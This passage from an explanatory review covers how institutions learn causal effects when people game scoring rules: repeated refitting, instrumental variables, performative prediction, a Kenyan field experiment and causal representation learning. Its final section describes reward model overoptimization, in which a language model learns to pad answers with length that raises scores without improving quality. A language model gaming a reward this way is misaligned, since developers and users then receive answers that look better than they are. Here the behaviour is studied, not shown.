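A bank may not want to publish rules that ignore most of what it knows about its customers. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2021) instead studies repeated refitting, which institutions already do. The learner publishes a linear rule, waits for a batch of people to respond, refits the rule by least squares to all the data so far, and repeats. Each person can make only a limited effort to change their features, and puts all of it into the one that raises their score most per unit of effort.

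In their example, a university has noticed two predictors of success: school grades and the make of car in which parents arrive on the visit day. If the two always go together in the old data, a rule fits equally well whether it uses only grades, only cars or any mixture of them. If the university rewards expensive cars, families rent them, the cars stop predicting success, and the next regression gives them less weight.

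The method learns only about features that somebody has changed, and it can get stuck. In another of the paper's examples, the outcome is

y = x₁ + 2x₂

and everyone starts with 0 on both features. The initial rule happens to favour x₁, so everyone raises x₁. The new data give x₁ its correct weight of 1 but contain no information about x₂. A common convention for such cases is to choose the smallest weights that fit, which gives x₂ a weight of 0. Nobody then has a reason to change x₂, and the university never learns that it matters twice as much.

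Bechavod and colleagues avoid this by adding a large weight in a direction the data have not yet covered. People have changed every feature after at most as many rounds as there are features. With suitable batch sizes, the error in the coefficients then shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of people. But the bank has to reward features whose value it doesn't know, which brings back some of the blind experimentation that the paper set out to avoid.

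The guarantee also assumes that the remaining noise in the outcome averages zero once we know all the features. The parents' car can meet this condition, since it may reveal nothing about a student that the grades don't. The payment record violates it because the record is an effect of repayment and so reveals more than income does. When everyone pads the record by the same amount, retraining changes only the intercept. If that amount varies between batches with variance v, a regression on the pooled data gives the record a weight of 1/(2 + v), which shrinks as v grows but never reaches zero.

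If applicants falsely report higher incomes, the lender can learn that the reported figure has no effect on repayment, but it learns nothing about the effect of actual income.

### The rule as an instrument

Hidden common causes defeat ordinary regression however often the lender repeats it. Harris, Ngo and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression*, get round them by using the published weights as an instrumental variable. In their model, averaged over applicants who face the same rule,

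x = b + Rθ
y = θ*·x + o

Here θ is the list of published weights, b is the features people start with, and R is a matrix that describes how far each feature moves when each weight changes. The list θ* gives the causal effects, and o is everything else that affects the outcome. Family wealth may influence both b and o.

The weights are a valid instrument under three conditions:

1. They affect the features.
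2. They affect the outcome only through the recorded features.
3. They are independent of people's hidden traits.

The estimate then takes two regressions and one division:

1. Regress the features on the weights. This gives R.
2. Regress the outcome on the weights. This gives Rθ*.
3. Divide the second result by the first, as matrices, to get θ*.

This example uses the lending model with family wealth, in which income has an effect of 1 on repayment and the record has none. The costs are those of the credit counsellor described earlier, who tidies records and finds people better-paid work for a single fee. The lender starts from an ordinary rule and tries two variants on random groups. Average features and repayment change as follows.

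| Change in the rule | Income | Record | Repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 more weight on income | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| 0.2 more weight on the record | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

The last column alone might suggest that the record matters, since rewarding it raises repayment. But income rose too. Each row gives one equation for the two effects:

0.4θ_X + 0.2θ_Z = 0.4
0.2θ_X + 0.2θ_Z = 0.2

The solution is θ_X = 1 and θ_Z = 0, which is correct even though the lender has no data on wealth. An ordinary regression within any one group gives income and record a weight of 0.6 each.

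The third condition is the one the lender has to secure itself. Suppose it used the first variant in a year when average family wealth was 0.1 higher, instead of assigning it at random. The extra wealth adds 0.1 to income and 0.2 to both record and repayment, so the first row becomes +0.5, +0.4 and +0.6. Solving the equations now gives an effect of 2 for income and −1 for the record. A lender that retrains every year can violate the condition without noticing, because this year's rule depends on last year's applicants, who may come from the same families and towns as this year's.

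Harris and colleagues suggest adding small random changes to a reasonable rule. Smaller changes require a larger sample. Their bound on the error is inversely proportional to the variance of the changes and to the square root of the number of people, so if the lender halves the variance, it needs four times as many applicants for the same bound.

They tested the method on data based on the records of 1,000 American students. They added a hidden social background, simulated the students' responses, and assumed that school grades affect university grades but scores on the SAT, an admissions test, do not. Ordinary regression gave an estimated effect of about 0.05 grade points for every 100 SAT points. The estimate from the instrument approached the correct value of zero as the number of simulated applicants rose to 5,000.

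The insurer's case violates the second condition, because rewarding car ownership also changes how people drive, which nobody records. The same calculation would give car ownership an effect of 2 and the licence an effect of −1. These numbers are right for deciding what to reward, but the features' own effects are 0 and 1. Harris and colleagues therefore recommend their model for traits that people can't easily change, such as social background, and consider Shavit and colleagues' model better suited to car insurance.

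### Outcomes that the lender never sees

A lender observes repayment only for the people it lends to. This breaks the instrument, because the weights also determine who those people are.

Suppose the lender in the basic model funds the half of its applicants with the highest scores. Before anyone responds to the rule, the noise term U_Y, which covers things like careful habits, averages 0 among funded applicants if the score is income alone and 0.46 if the score is the record alone. A lender that compared the two rules would mistake this difference in selection for an effect of the features.

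*Causal Strategic Learning with Competitive Selection* (Vo, Aadil and colleagues, 2023) proposes a fix for institutions that select by rank. The lender publishes a rule in one round and the same rule with every weight doubled in another. Doubling the weights leaves the ranking unchanged but, in the paper's model, doubles how far people change their features. If everyone responds by the same amount, the lender funds the same kinds of people in both rounds, and the difference in their average repayment depends only on how far their features moved. Several such pairs of rounds are enough to calculate the features' effects on repayment.

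The repair works only if everyone responds alike, which the researchers acknowledge is a simplification. Applicants must also care about the score itself. Doubling all the weights gives someone who cares only about getting the loan no reason to try harder, since their chance of selection at any given rank stays the same.

The problem gets worse with several lenders because applicants respond to all the published rules at once and accept at most one offer, so each lender's customers depend on its rivals' rules. Vo and colleagues show that the estimates are still correct if all the lenders rescale their rules in the same rounds, and they suggest that a regulator coordinate this. They tested the method only in simulations.

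### Predictions that change the outcome

So far, the lender's rule has influenced repayment only by leading people to change their features. A prediction can also act on the outcome directly, for example through the interest rate a borrower has to pay. Researchers call this outcome performativity. To choose a new rule, the lender then needs to know

E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

which is the average repayment of people with income x if the lender gives them the prediction ŷ, whatever its usual rule would have predicted.

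Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove that ordinary records don't identify this quantity if the prediction is a fixed function of the features. Everyone with the same income has received the same prediction, so the lender can't separate the effect of income from the effect of the prediction. Suppose the lender has always predicted ŷ = x and has found that people repay 1.5x on average. At least three explanations fit these records, and they imply different outcomes if the lender switches to ŷ = 0.5x.

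| Explanation | Average repayment, old rule | Average repayment, new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Y = x + 0.5ŷ | 1.5x | 1.25x |
| Y = 1.5x | 1.5x | 1.5x |
| Y = 1.5ŷ | 1.5x | 0.75x |

A model of repayment that includes the saved old predictions as an extra input can do worse when the rule changes than a model without them. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found the same problem using US census data with simulated effects, where the model with the extra input attributed everything to the prediction, as in the last row. If the first row is the truth, the last row is wrong by 0.5x under the new rule, and the middle row by only 0.25x.

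The researchers found three situations in which the extra input does help.

Randomising predictions is the most dependable way to learn how they affect outcomes. If a lender adds random noise to its predictions, people with the same income receive different ones, and comparing these people's outcomes shows the effect of the prediction. Some institutions already add noise to protect privacy. In lending, however, this would mean setting interest rates partly at random, which the researchers note regulation currently prohibits. If the noise is small, the results apply only to new rules whose predictions stay close to the old ones.

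An overparameterised rule, one more complex than the direct relation between features and outcome, can take the place of noise. Suppose the lender knows that income affects repayment in a straight line, but its rule was curved:

ŷ = x + 0.2x²

If repayment is 1.5x + 0.1x², the squared term can only come through the prediction. Dividing 0.1 by 0.2 gives the prediction an effect of 0.5. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues consider such a mismatch plausible because modern models are often much more complex than what they describe. But lenders usually adopt a curved rule because repayment seems to follow a curve. If it does, this calculation attributes part of income's effect to the prediction.

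Discrete predictions offer a third opportunity. If the lender only approves or rejects, people just above and just below the threshold are almost identical but receive different decisions, so a jump in the outcome at the threshold measures the effect of approval. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. The lender can extend the result to people far from the threshold only by assuming that approval affects everyone equally.

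In the census tests, each of the three reduced the error under a new rule to that of a model trained on data from that rule, and even a little noise was enough. The researchers generated the outcomes from formulas that met their conditions, so the tests can't measure how often real institutions meet them. They also assume that people don't change their features in response to the rule, and that one person's prediction doesn't affect anyone else. A lender whose applicants both pad their records and suffer from high interest rates would need to combine this analysis with the earlier ones.

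### Testing whether a prediction matters

Before estimating such an effect, an institution may want to test whether it exists. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, July 2026) describes a test for predictions with two values. The institution assigns each person's prediction by coin toss, waits for the outcomes, and compares the two groups with a standard significance test. Random assignment is needed because a working model gives different predictions to people who already differ, so their outcomes could differ even if the predictions had no effect.

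If the outcome occurs with probability α₀ after one prediction and α₁ after the other, they estimate the number of people needed in each group as

N = 3.84 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

for a test at the 5% level. If 80% of people repay after one prediction and 90% after the other, N is about 98. If the rates are 80% and 81%, it is about 12,000. These numbers are too low for planning a study. At size N the expected difference only just reaches significance, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. For an 80% chance of finding it, the institution needs roughly twice as many people.

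Gower-Winter and Krempl call the cases that a given budget can't resolve "regions of indistinguishability". They suggest that where effects may be subtle and random predictions are costly or unethical, deploying a model at all may be wrong unless some other method can detect those effects. The test can also miss a strong effect that helps some people and harms others, because it compares only averages.

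They found no dataset made for studying such effects, so they used one from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had placed recommended items at random on the left, in the centre or on the right of the page. Treating the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome, they found an effect for menswear (p = 0.014) but not for womenswear (p = 0.87). The menswear effect was so small that tests on samples of 100,000 detected it only about half the time. The data come from real shoppers and randomised positions, but an item's position on the page is not a prediction about the shopper.

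### What the experiments cost

Loans take years to succeed or fail. A lender with 12 features that followed the outcome algorithm of Shavit and colleagues would need to try 13 rules. With three-year loans, trying them one after another would take 39 years. Trying them all at once would take three years, but applicants would face different rules at the same time and might hear about each other's rules. Shavit and colleagues recommend such methods mainly where outcomes arrive quickly, and they assume that new people arrive in every round. Applicants who come back have already changed their features in response to an earlier rule.

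These experiments can harm the people in them. The lender has to reward padding a record to discover that it doesn't improve repayment, so applicants spend money or effort on padding. The insurer that tests a reward for motorcycle licences makes some of its customers more reckless. Predictions also get worse during the trials, so some people who would have repaid don't get a loan. Harris and colleagues accept that random rules may seem unfair and leave it to the institution to decide how much variation is acceptable.

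The algorithms of Shavit et al., Bechavod et al. and Harris et al. all assume linear effects. A lender that has seen incomes rise by 0.4 knows only the effect of a rise of that size. A straight line fitted to such data would not show whether the effect reverses for larger rises, as it did in the spam test described earlier. Mendler-Dünner et al. advise changing a rule in small steps for a similar reason, which slows the learning further.

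### How real people respond

The evidence that these algorithms recover causes comes from proofs and simulations in which people respond as the model assumes. Studies of real people have examined how they respond to a rule, but not whether an institution can learn causes from those responses. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) reports that in a field experiment in Kenya, people who saw a scoring rule's weights tended to change their features in the right direction, but by very different amounts.

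In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) asked 100 people in the United States to advise a relative applying to college. The participants saw a bar chart of the true weights an AI system gave to each part of the application, such as the résumé and the cover letter. They had 10 hours to divide among the parts, with diminishing returns to each.

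| Rule | Participants | Best possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two features, similar weights | 27 | 21 |
| Four features, similar weights | 25 | 14 |
| Two features, unequal weights | 24 | 5 |
| Four features, unequal weights | 24 | 1 |

With unequal weights, most people spent too little time on the most important feature. With four features, they gave it about four hours less than they should have, and 18 of the 24 spent time on the least important one, which was always a waste. The admission task was hypothetical, so people with more at stake might do better.

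Mistakes like these don't necessarily bias the instrumental variable estimate. It uses the changes people actually made, so if each feature has the same effect on everyone, it can remain correct even when people respond badly. The outcome algorithm of Shavit and colleagues is more vulnerable to them. It tests each feature under a rule that rewards only that feature, which is one of the easiest kinds of rule to understand. It then adds up the results to choose a rule with many unequal weights, the kind that people in the study handled worst.

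## Keeping manipulable features and modelling the cost of changing them

A lender that can roughly forecast how applicants will respond can keep the payment record instead of dropping it. The lender can estimate how much applicants will pad the record at each possible weight, then choose the weight that predicts best after the padding.

### Uneven padding

Suppose applicant i raises their record by w × g_i, where w is the weight on the record, 1 − w is the weight on income, and g_i measures how easily that applicant can pad. This is the best response if an applicant's benefit equals their score and raising the record by d has a cost of d²/(2g_i). In the earlier example, everyone padded by four times the weight, so g_i was 4 for all applicants. Now let g_i vary across applicants with mean 4 and variance 16, independently of everything else in the model, so that many pad a little and some pad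 a lot.

The lender can correct the average shift with a new intercept. It can't correct the differences between applicants, because it doesn't know anyone's g_i. The error is then

(1 − w)² + w² + 16w⁴

The last term comes from uneven padding. It grows with the fourth power of the weight because a higher weight makes applicants pad more and also makes the prediction more sensitive to padding. The same formula appeared earlier for a lender whose software couldn't adjust its intercept, but with uneven padding it applies even when the software can adjust the intercept.

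Retraining therefore follows the same path as in that example, with the weight swinging around 0.295 and slowly settling there. If the last weight was w, the next one is 1/(2 + 16w²). Near 0.295, each round moves the weight to the other side of that value and shrinks the gap by about 18%. If the variance of g_i is above 32, each round widens the gap instead, and the weight never settles.

### Committing to a lower weight

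In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) use a similar linear model to prove that the weight retraining settles on is too high, even for an institution that cares only about accuracy. They divide the error into information loss, which is the error of the best linear prediction from the padded data, and misallocation loss, which is the extra error from using any other rule on those data.

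| Rule | Weight on record | Information loss | Misallocation loss | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old weight | 0.5 | 0.833 | 0.667 | 1.5 |
| Retrain until stable | 0.295 | 0.705 | 0 | 0.705 |
| Commit to the best weight | 0.25 | 0.667 | 0.021 | 0.6875 |
| Drop the record | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Retraining removes the misallocation loss but ignores how the weight affects the data. Suppose the lender lowers its weight by 0.01 from the stable value. On the existing data, this raises the error by only about 0.0003, because the old weight was the best fit and error changes little near its minimum. But applicants then pad less, which lowers the error by about 0.0075.

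To get this benefit, the lender has to keep the lower weight even though retraining would raise it to 0.33. In an example by Frankel and Kartik, the stable weight is 0.7 and the best committed weight is 0.6. With the weight at 0.6, a regression would give 0.75.

In the lending example, keeping the record at a moderate weight gives most of the improvement over dropping it, and commitment adds less than 0.02. Commitment helps more when padding is so uneven that retraining doesn't settle.

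Dropping the record is never the best choice in this model. A small weight on the record reduces the error roughly in proportion to the weight, while the harm from padding grows roughly with the weight's fourth power. The earlier worst-case argument for using only causes leads to a different conclusion because it assumes that shifts can be any size, whatever the weight. Here, applicants pad only because the record counts, so a small weight causes little padding.

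Competition makes commitment harder. Suppose all lenders use a weight of 0.25. A lender too small to affect how much applicants pad can cut its error from 0.688 to 0.667 by switching to 0.33. If every lender does the same, padding increases and their error rises to 0.705. Frankel and Kartik therefore see the stable weight as a forecast for a competitive market, and the lower weight as a possible aim for government intervention.

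Lowering the weight can also increase the lender's error if padding doesn't increase smoothly. Suppose a credit-repair firm sells a single package that raises a record by 3, at prices spread evenly across applicants from 0 to 1.5. At a weight of 0.5, the package adds 1.5 to the score, so everyone buys it. The lender subtracts the uniform shift, and its error is 0.5. At a weight of 0.25, only half of the applicants buy it. The lender can't tell which ones did, and its error rises to 0.77.

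### Penalties that follow from costs

Statisticians already shrink the weights of predictors for a different reason, to avoid fitting chance patterns in a small sample. Ridge regression adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Lasso uses the sum of their absolute values instead, which can set some weights to exactly zero.

*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) connects the ridge and lasso penalties to the cost of manipulation. If changing any feature by d costs cd²/2, everyone changes feature j by w_j/c, where w_j is the feature's weight, and this adds w_j²/c to their prediction. Over all features, the predictions are too high by an amount proportional to the sum of the squared weights, as in the ridge penalty. If costs are instead negligible up to some limit and then rise extremely steeply, everyone moves each feature by about the same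 amount whatever its weight, so the bias is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, as in the lasso penalty.

The match depends on the form of the costs. If the cost depends on the percentage by which a person changes a feature, people with larger values change them by more. Hennessy and Goodhart show that the standard penalties are inappropriate in this case. The correction lowers the intercept when costs are absolute and the slopes when they are percentage-based.

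Even when the penalty has the right form, cross-validation, the usual way of choosing its size, doesn't work. It tests candidate rules on past cases held out from the fitting, but people hadn't manipulated their features in those cases either, so the test doesn't detect the bias. Hennessy and Goodhart instead evaluate each candidate rule on the data as they would look after people had responded to that rule, which requires knowing the costs of manipulation.

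Most of their analysis, as Frankel and Kartik point out, concerns manipulation that loses no information once the institution allows for it. It can still be expensive for applicants. When everyone could pad equally and the weight was 0.5, each applicant spent 0.5 on padding, and the new intercept cancelled everyone's gain. With quadratic costs, this spending is proportional to the square of the weight, so halving the weight cuts it by three quarters. A lender that considers only its own error has no reason to take that saving into account.

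### When padding adds information

So far, we have assumed that applicants' ability to pad is unrelated to how well they repay. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, workers signal their ability through education, which is easier for able workers to get. Employers can then use education to identify able workers, even if workers learn nothing from it.

The same can happen with payment records. Suppose careful people are better at disputing entries and filling in forms. Let g_i = 4 + 4U_Y, where U_Y is the noise in repayment that includes careful habits. The average and variance of g_i are the same as before. Apart from a constant, the padded record is now

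x + (1 + 4w)U_Y + U_Z

Padding amplifies the effect of carefulness on the record, while the clerical noise U_Z stays the same. If careless people pad more instead, perhaps because they need the loan more, the factor is 1 − 4w. At a weight of 0.25, their padding cancels the effect, and the record adds no information beyond income.

| Who pads more | Stable weight | Error | Best committed weight | Error |
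|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful people | 0.354 | 0.146 | 0.367 | 0.144 |
| Unrelated to repayment | 0.295 | 0.705 | 0.250 | 0.688 |
| Careless people | 0.198 | 0.959 | 0.110 | 0.893 |

In the first row, padding reduces the error well below the 0.5 that the lender achieved before anyone responded, and the lender should commit to slightly more weight than retraining would find. In the last row, the record is almost worthless, and retraining doesn't reach the stable weight because the weight swings between positive and negative values.

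Frankel and Kartik describe the extreme version of the favourable case, in which people with higher types always find it easier to raise the feature. There is then an equilibrium in which the feature reveals each person's type exactly, and commitment can't improve on it. Their own result applies when the ability to game is a separate trait that makes the feature less informative about type. A lender therefore needs to know who pads the feature as well as how much they pad it, and can't learn this from data collected before anyone had a reason to pad.

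### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested the approach on people with money at stake (*Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, 2025). They worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, to recruit 1,557 smartphone owners and install an app that recorded over 1,000 features of how each person used their phone. The app imitated digital lenders, which are common in Kenya and turn similar data into credit scores. Regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid people according to its predictions of traits such as income or intelligence.

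The experiment first measured what it costs people to change their behaviour. In some weeks, participants had no reason to change anything. In others, the app offered a randomly chosen reward for a single behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call.

The estimates imply that a reward of one cent per action leads a typical participant to send about 29 more texts a week, make two more calls or receive one more call. Complex features, such as how much someone's texting varies from day to day, were harder to change. People with advanced technical skills found changes 9% easier on average. When unexplained differences between people are also counted, someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found changes twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

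Some of these estimates are imprecise. In a simpler analysis, a reward of one cent per text led to 24.5 more texts, with a standard error of 16. The evidence that people responded to the rewards in general is much stronger (p < 0.001).

The researchers then fitted two rules for each trait. The standard rule used lasso on data from the weeks without incentives. The "strategy-robust" rule minimised the expected error after people had responded to it, as the lender does by committing to 0.25. For income, the standard rule deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent, and the robust rule deducted 0.11 cents. The robust rule also gave no reward for texts received, which are easy to increase, but kept most of the standard rule's reward for making calls.

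In the final weeks, participants saw offers of payment, such as up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they were high earners. Some saw only the offer, while others also saw the formula and a calculator that showed how changing their behaviour would affect their pay. The table shows the typical gap (root mean squared error), in dollars, between what people received and what they should have received given their actual traits.

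| Rule | Formula secret | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.78 | 4.64 |
| Strategy-robust | 3.71 | 4.13 |

Disclosure raised the standard rule's error by 23%. The robust rule's error when disclosed was 9.3% higher than the standard rule's error when kept secret. An earlier version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), reported these differences as 23% and about 8%, and *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023) reported them as 17% and 6%. The latest online appendix, which Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) published in August, has the same average errors as the table.

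With disclosure, the robust rule outperformed the standard one by 11% across eight traits (p = 0.021). For income alone, the advantage was 5%, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495).

According to the appendix, the researchers chose traits partly because the two rules differed for them, so the robust rule's advantage may be smaller for other traits. The study's registered plan did not include that criterion. The appendix also reports results for people whom the app had never paid for the particular behaviours in the rule. The robust rule still did better with disclosure in this group, with an error of $4.11 against $4.68 for the standard rule. But the standard rule's error was higher when the formula was secret, at $5.12, than when it was disclosed, although the $5.12 figure is imprecise. The evidence that the robust rule does better under disclosure is therefore firmer than the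 23% estimate of the loss from disclosure.

### Dropping, retraining and secrecy

Björkegren and colleagues call the practice of using only features that seem stable a "dogmatic prior" about costs. It treats every included feature as impossible to manipulate and every excluded one as costless to manipulate, while most features lie in between. In simulations based on the Kenyan estimates, excluding the most manipulable features made rules harder to game but sometimes less accurate, and in extreme cases left no feature predictive enough to use.

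In these simulations, retraining came close to the robust rule after about four rounds, but then got worse. For intelligence, it eventually did worse than no retraining.

In the experiment, even the standard rule was more accurate when secret than the robust rule was when disclosed. People who didn't know the formula mostly guessed wrong about what it rewarded. Björkegren and colleagues estimated how each behaviour in the rules changed, and 61% of the changes went against the direction that the secret rule rewarded. When the rule was disclosed, 75% went in the rewarded direction, though most of these estimates were too imprecise to be statistically significant individually.

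But each offer lasted less than a week, and nobody received a secret offer for a trait after seeing its formula. The experiment therefore couldn't show what happens when people have months to work out a rule and share what they find. The researchers describe a press report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a digital lender's decisions for several months, then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. Keeping a decision rule secret also conflicts with European Union law, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions.

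Uncertainty about a rule can also discourage gaming because people who dislike risk put less effort into changing a feature when they aren't sure how much it counts. An institution could exploit this by keeping its rule vague, but people would then know less about how it judges them.

### When the cost estimates are wrong

A lender will never know exactly how its applicants respond. The next table shows the error when it assumes a standard deviation of 4 in g_i, and therefore commits to a weight of 0.25, but the true standard deviation is different. For comparison, dropping the record always gives an error of 1.

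| True standard deviation of g_i | Best weight | Error at best weight | Error at 0.25 | Error at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.50 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 4.50 |
| 12 | 0.14 | 0.81 | 1.19 | 9.50 |

The lender can underestimate the spread by a factor of two and still do better than by dropping the record. It does worse only when the true standard deviation is above about 9.8. A rough estimate may therefore be enough, as long as the lender notices when a new service suddenly makes padding much cheaper.

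The Kenyan results also suggest that the method doesn't need a precise model of how people respond. The researchers' model predicted that disclosure would raise the standard rule's error to $7.78, far above the actual $4.64. For the robust rule, it predicted $4.02, close to the actual $4.13. Björkegren and colleagues interpret this to mean that the method works mainly by avoiding rules that are very easy to game, which doesn't require predicting exactly how much people would game them.

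The researchers also tried a cheaper way to estimate the costs, by asking 13 experts and 158 online workers how much a typical Kenyan would change each behaviour for a given reward. These estimates had a correlation of only 0.30 with those from the experiment. In simulations for income, a rule based on the survey estimates still achieved about four fifths of the improvement possible with the experimental ones. For intelligence, the survey estimates gave no improvement, and even the experimental ones hardly helped.

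Errors in the assumed behaviour are harder to allow for. The model assumes that people weigh costs and benefits correctly and that doubling a reward doubles the response. The second assumption held roughly in Kenya, but people responded less to deductions than to rewards, although the experiment included few deductions. The researchers estimated costs from offers that rewarded one behaviour at a time, then used those costs to predict responses to rules that combined up to three behaviours. In the college admissions study described earlier, people handled rules with several unequal weights badly. This may be one reason the model predicted too much gaming of the standard rule.

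Mistakes of this kind can help or hurt the lender. If everyone pads half as much as the model predicts, the spread is also half as large, and the lender has merely been too cautious. But if only some people understand the rule, padding becomes more uneven. The lender will capture this effect if it measures the spread from actual responses, but not if it derives the spread from the prices of credit-repair services.

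### Responses that change the outcome

Frankel and Kartik's model and the Kenyan study both treat every response as gaming. The 2020 version explicitly leaves out behaviours that cause the outcome. This was reasonable for the experiment, because making more phone calls doesn't make someone a high earner. A lender that applied the same method to income could make a serious mistake, because earning more can make a borrower more likely to repay.

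Suppose the lender uses only income, and applicants raise their incomes by the weight on income times h_i, which has a variance of 16 and is independent of everything else. Suppose also that the lender wrongly assumes that these rises don't affect repayment. For a weight of a, it then expects an error of

(1 − a)² + 1 + 16a⁴

which is smallest at a weight of about 0.28. In fact, repayment rises one for one with income. Even with the right intercept, the error at that weight is 2.17, which is worse than predicting the same repayment for everyone. The causal weight of 1 would have kept the error at 1. By cutting the weight, the lender also reduces applicants' reason to earn more.

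The lender can't detect this mistake from cost data alone. Padding a record and taking a second job may cost the same and respond to the weights in the same way, even though only the job improves repayment. Some of the cost functions discussed earlier encode which changes improve the outcome, but the Kenyan estimates measure only effort. To decide which features to treat as manipulable proxies, the lender still needs a causal graph or an experiment that follows applicants until their loans fall due.

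The method also requires the lender to know the causal effect of each weight on each feature, including features the lender didn't reward. In Kenya, paying people for missed incoming calls also led them to send more texts, perhaps to ask friends to call. Randomly assigning rewards can reveal such effects, but the researchers estimated most of them too imprecisely to use and set them to zero.

The lender must also know whether the people who respond most are better or worse borrowers than they appear. The Kenyan method accounts for this only as far as gaming ability varies with technical skill, and it treats the remaining differences in gaming ability as unrelated to the traits it predicts. If careless applicants padded more for reasons the lender hadn't recorded, the method would set a weight of 0.25 in the earlier example, even though the record adds nothing there.

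The two approaches can work together. In the basic lending model, the weights on income and record add up to 1, so when someone earns more and their record improves accordingly, their score rises by exactly as much as their repayment. This constraint comes from the causal model, and any split of the weight between the two features can meet it. The cost of padding then determines how much weight the record should get.

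## Text inputs and reward models

The lender's data come as a table, with one column for income and another for the payment record. Suppose applicants instead send a letter explaining why they will repay. No single word in the letter causes repayment. The word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and an applicant can describe the same steady job in many ways. Images have the same problem, since a pixel has no fixed meaning. The lender has to decide what the variables are before drawing causal arrows between them.

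It can name attributes in advance, such as "has a steady job", and have people or a language model label every letter. Or it can try to learn the attributes from the letters, an approach researchers call causal representation learning.

### Recovering attributes from raw data

Causal representation learning treats each text or image as a few hidden factors mixed by an unknown function, and aims to recover those factors.

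Ordinary data from one source are not enough. Suppose two factors, content C and style S, generate the letters, and both are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Now define two other factors:

A = (C + S)/√2
B = (C − S)/√2

A and B are also independent with variance 1, and they contain the same information as C and S. A and B could therefore produce any collection of letters that C and S could. If only content matters for repayment, a program that learned A and B would identify both as causes, and changing only the style would change both. *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (2023) states the general result that recovering the underlying variables is impossible without extra supervision or enough variety in the data.

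Interventions can supply that variety. Suppose a second batch of letters passed through an office that rewrote them all in the same style. In this batch S has a single value while A and B still vary, so a program can find S by looking for a factor that doesn't vary. Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, prove that interventions which fix a factor completely make it possible to recover the factors, apart from their order and scale. With weaker interventions, each recovered factor may remain mixed with a few others. The survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) notes that the guarantee covers only the factors that somebody intervened on.

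Pairs that show the same item before and after a change are even more informative. According to *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023), researchers have used such pairs to recover the hidden factors without assuming a particular form for the equations. But all the results the paper compares assume that the raw data determine the hidden factors exactly and that these factors share no unrecorded causes. Letters violate the first assumption if two applicants with different prospects can write the same letter. An example in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) also shows that a causal model can mispredict the effects of interventions even when its factors have been recovered correctly.

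### A reward model as a predictor

A reward model is a predictor with text as its input. To build one, a developer shows people pairs of answers to the same question and records which answer they prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the developer fits it so that

P(people prefer answer 1 to answer 2) = 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

The developer then uses the scores to improve a language model's answers. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write answers that score well. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

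When a reward model scores answers, the answers take the place of the applicants, but an optimiser changes their features, whereas applicants change their own. Padding an answer takes almost no effort, and the optimiser can try far more variations during training than any applicant could.

Suppose writers who make more effort produce answers that are both better and longer:

length ← effort → quality → preference

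Let E denote effort, and let E and all the noise terms be independent with variance 1:

Q = E + U_Q (quality)
L = E + U_L (length)
M = Q + U_M (the signs of quality that the reward model can detect)

The best prediction of quality is then 0.6M + 0.2L, with a squared error of 0.6. Without length, the best prediction is 2M/3, with a squared error of 0.67. Length has no effect on quality, but it gets some weight because it contains information about effort.

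If the developer only chooses among answers by the original writers, the equations still hold, and answers with a score of 2 have an average quality of 2. But training a language model can replace the equation for length, because the model can learn to write longer answers without adding content. Each unit of padding then adds 0.2 to the score without raising quality. Once every answer contains more than about 1.3 units of padding, the score that ignores length is more accurate.

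*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes this mechanism as causal Goodhart, with informativeness rather than effort as the common cause. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a similar graph in which length has no effect on preference. An ordinary regression still gives length a weight of about 0.53, and a causal adjustment brings that weight close to zero.

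### What happens under optimisation

Gao and colleagues studied how optimisation affects the quality of answers. Human judgements are expensive, so they treated a large reward model's scores as the true scores. The large model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and check smaller reward models. They then optimised language models against the smaller models and tracked the large model's score, which rose at first and later fell.

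They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the language model's distribution of answers has moved from where it began. For best-of-n sampling, the change in the true score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

This peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the d inside the bracket. Larger reward models had a smaller β.

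Gao and colleagues expect causal Goodhart to act much like noise in the score, which slows the gain in quality but doesn't reverse it. They attribute the fall in quality mainly to answers unlike those in the training data, such as answers so long that extra length no longer correlates with quality. Their experiment didn't separate the two mechanisms. If they are right, correcting for a common cause would not fix the main source of the fall.

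### Making the score independent of length

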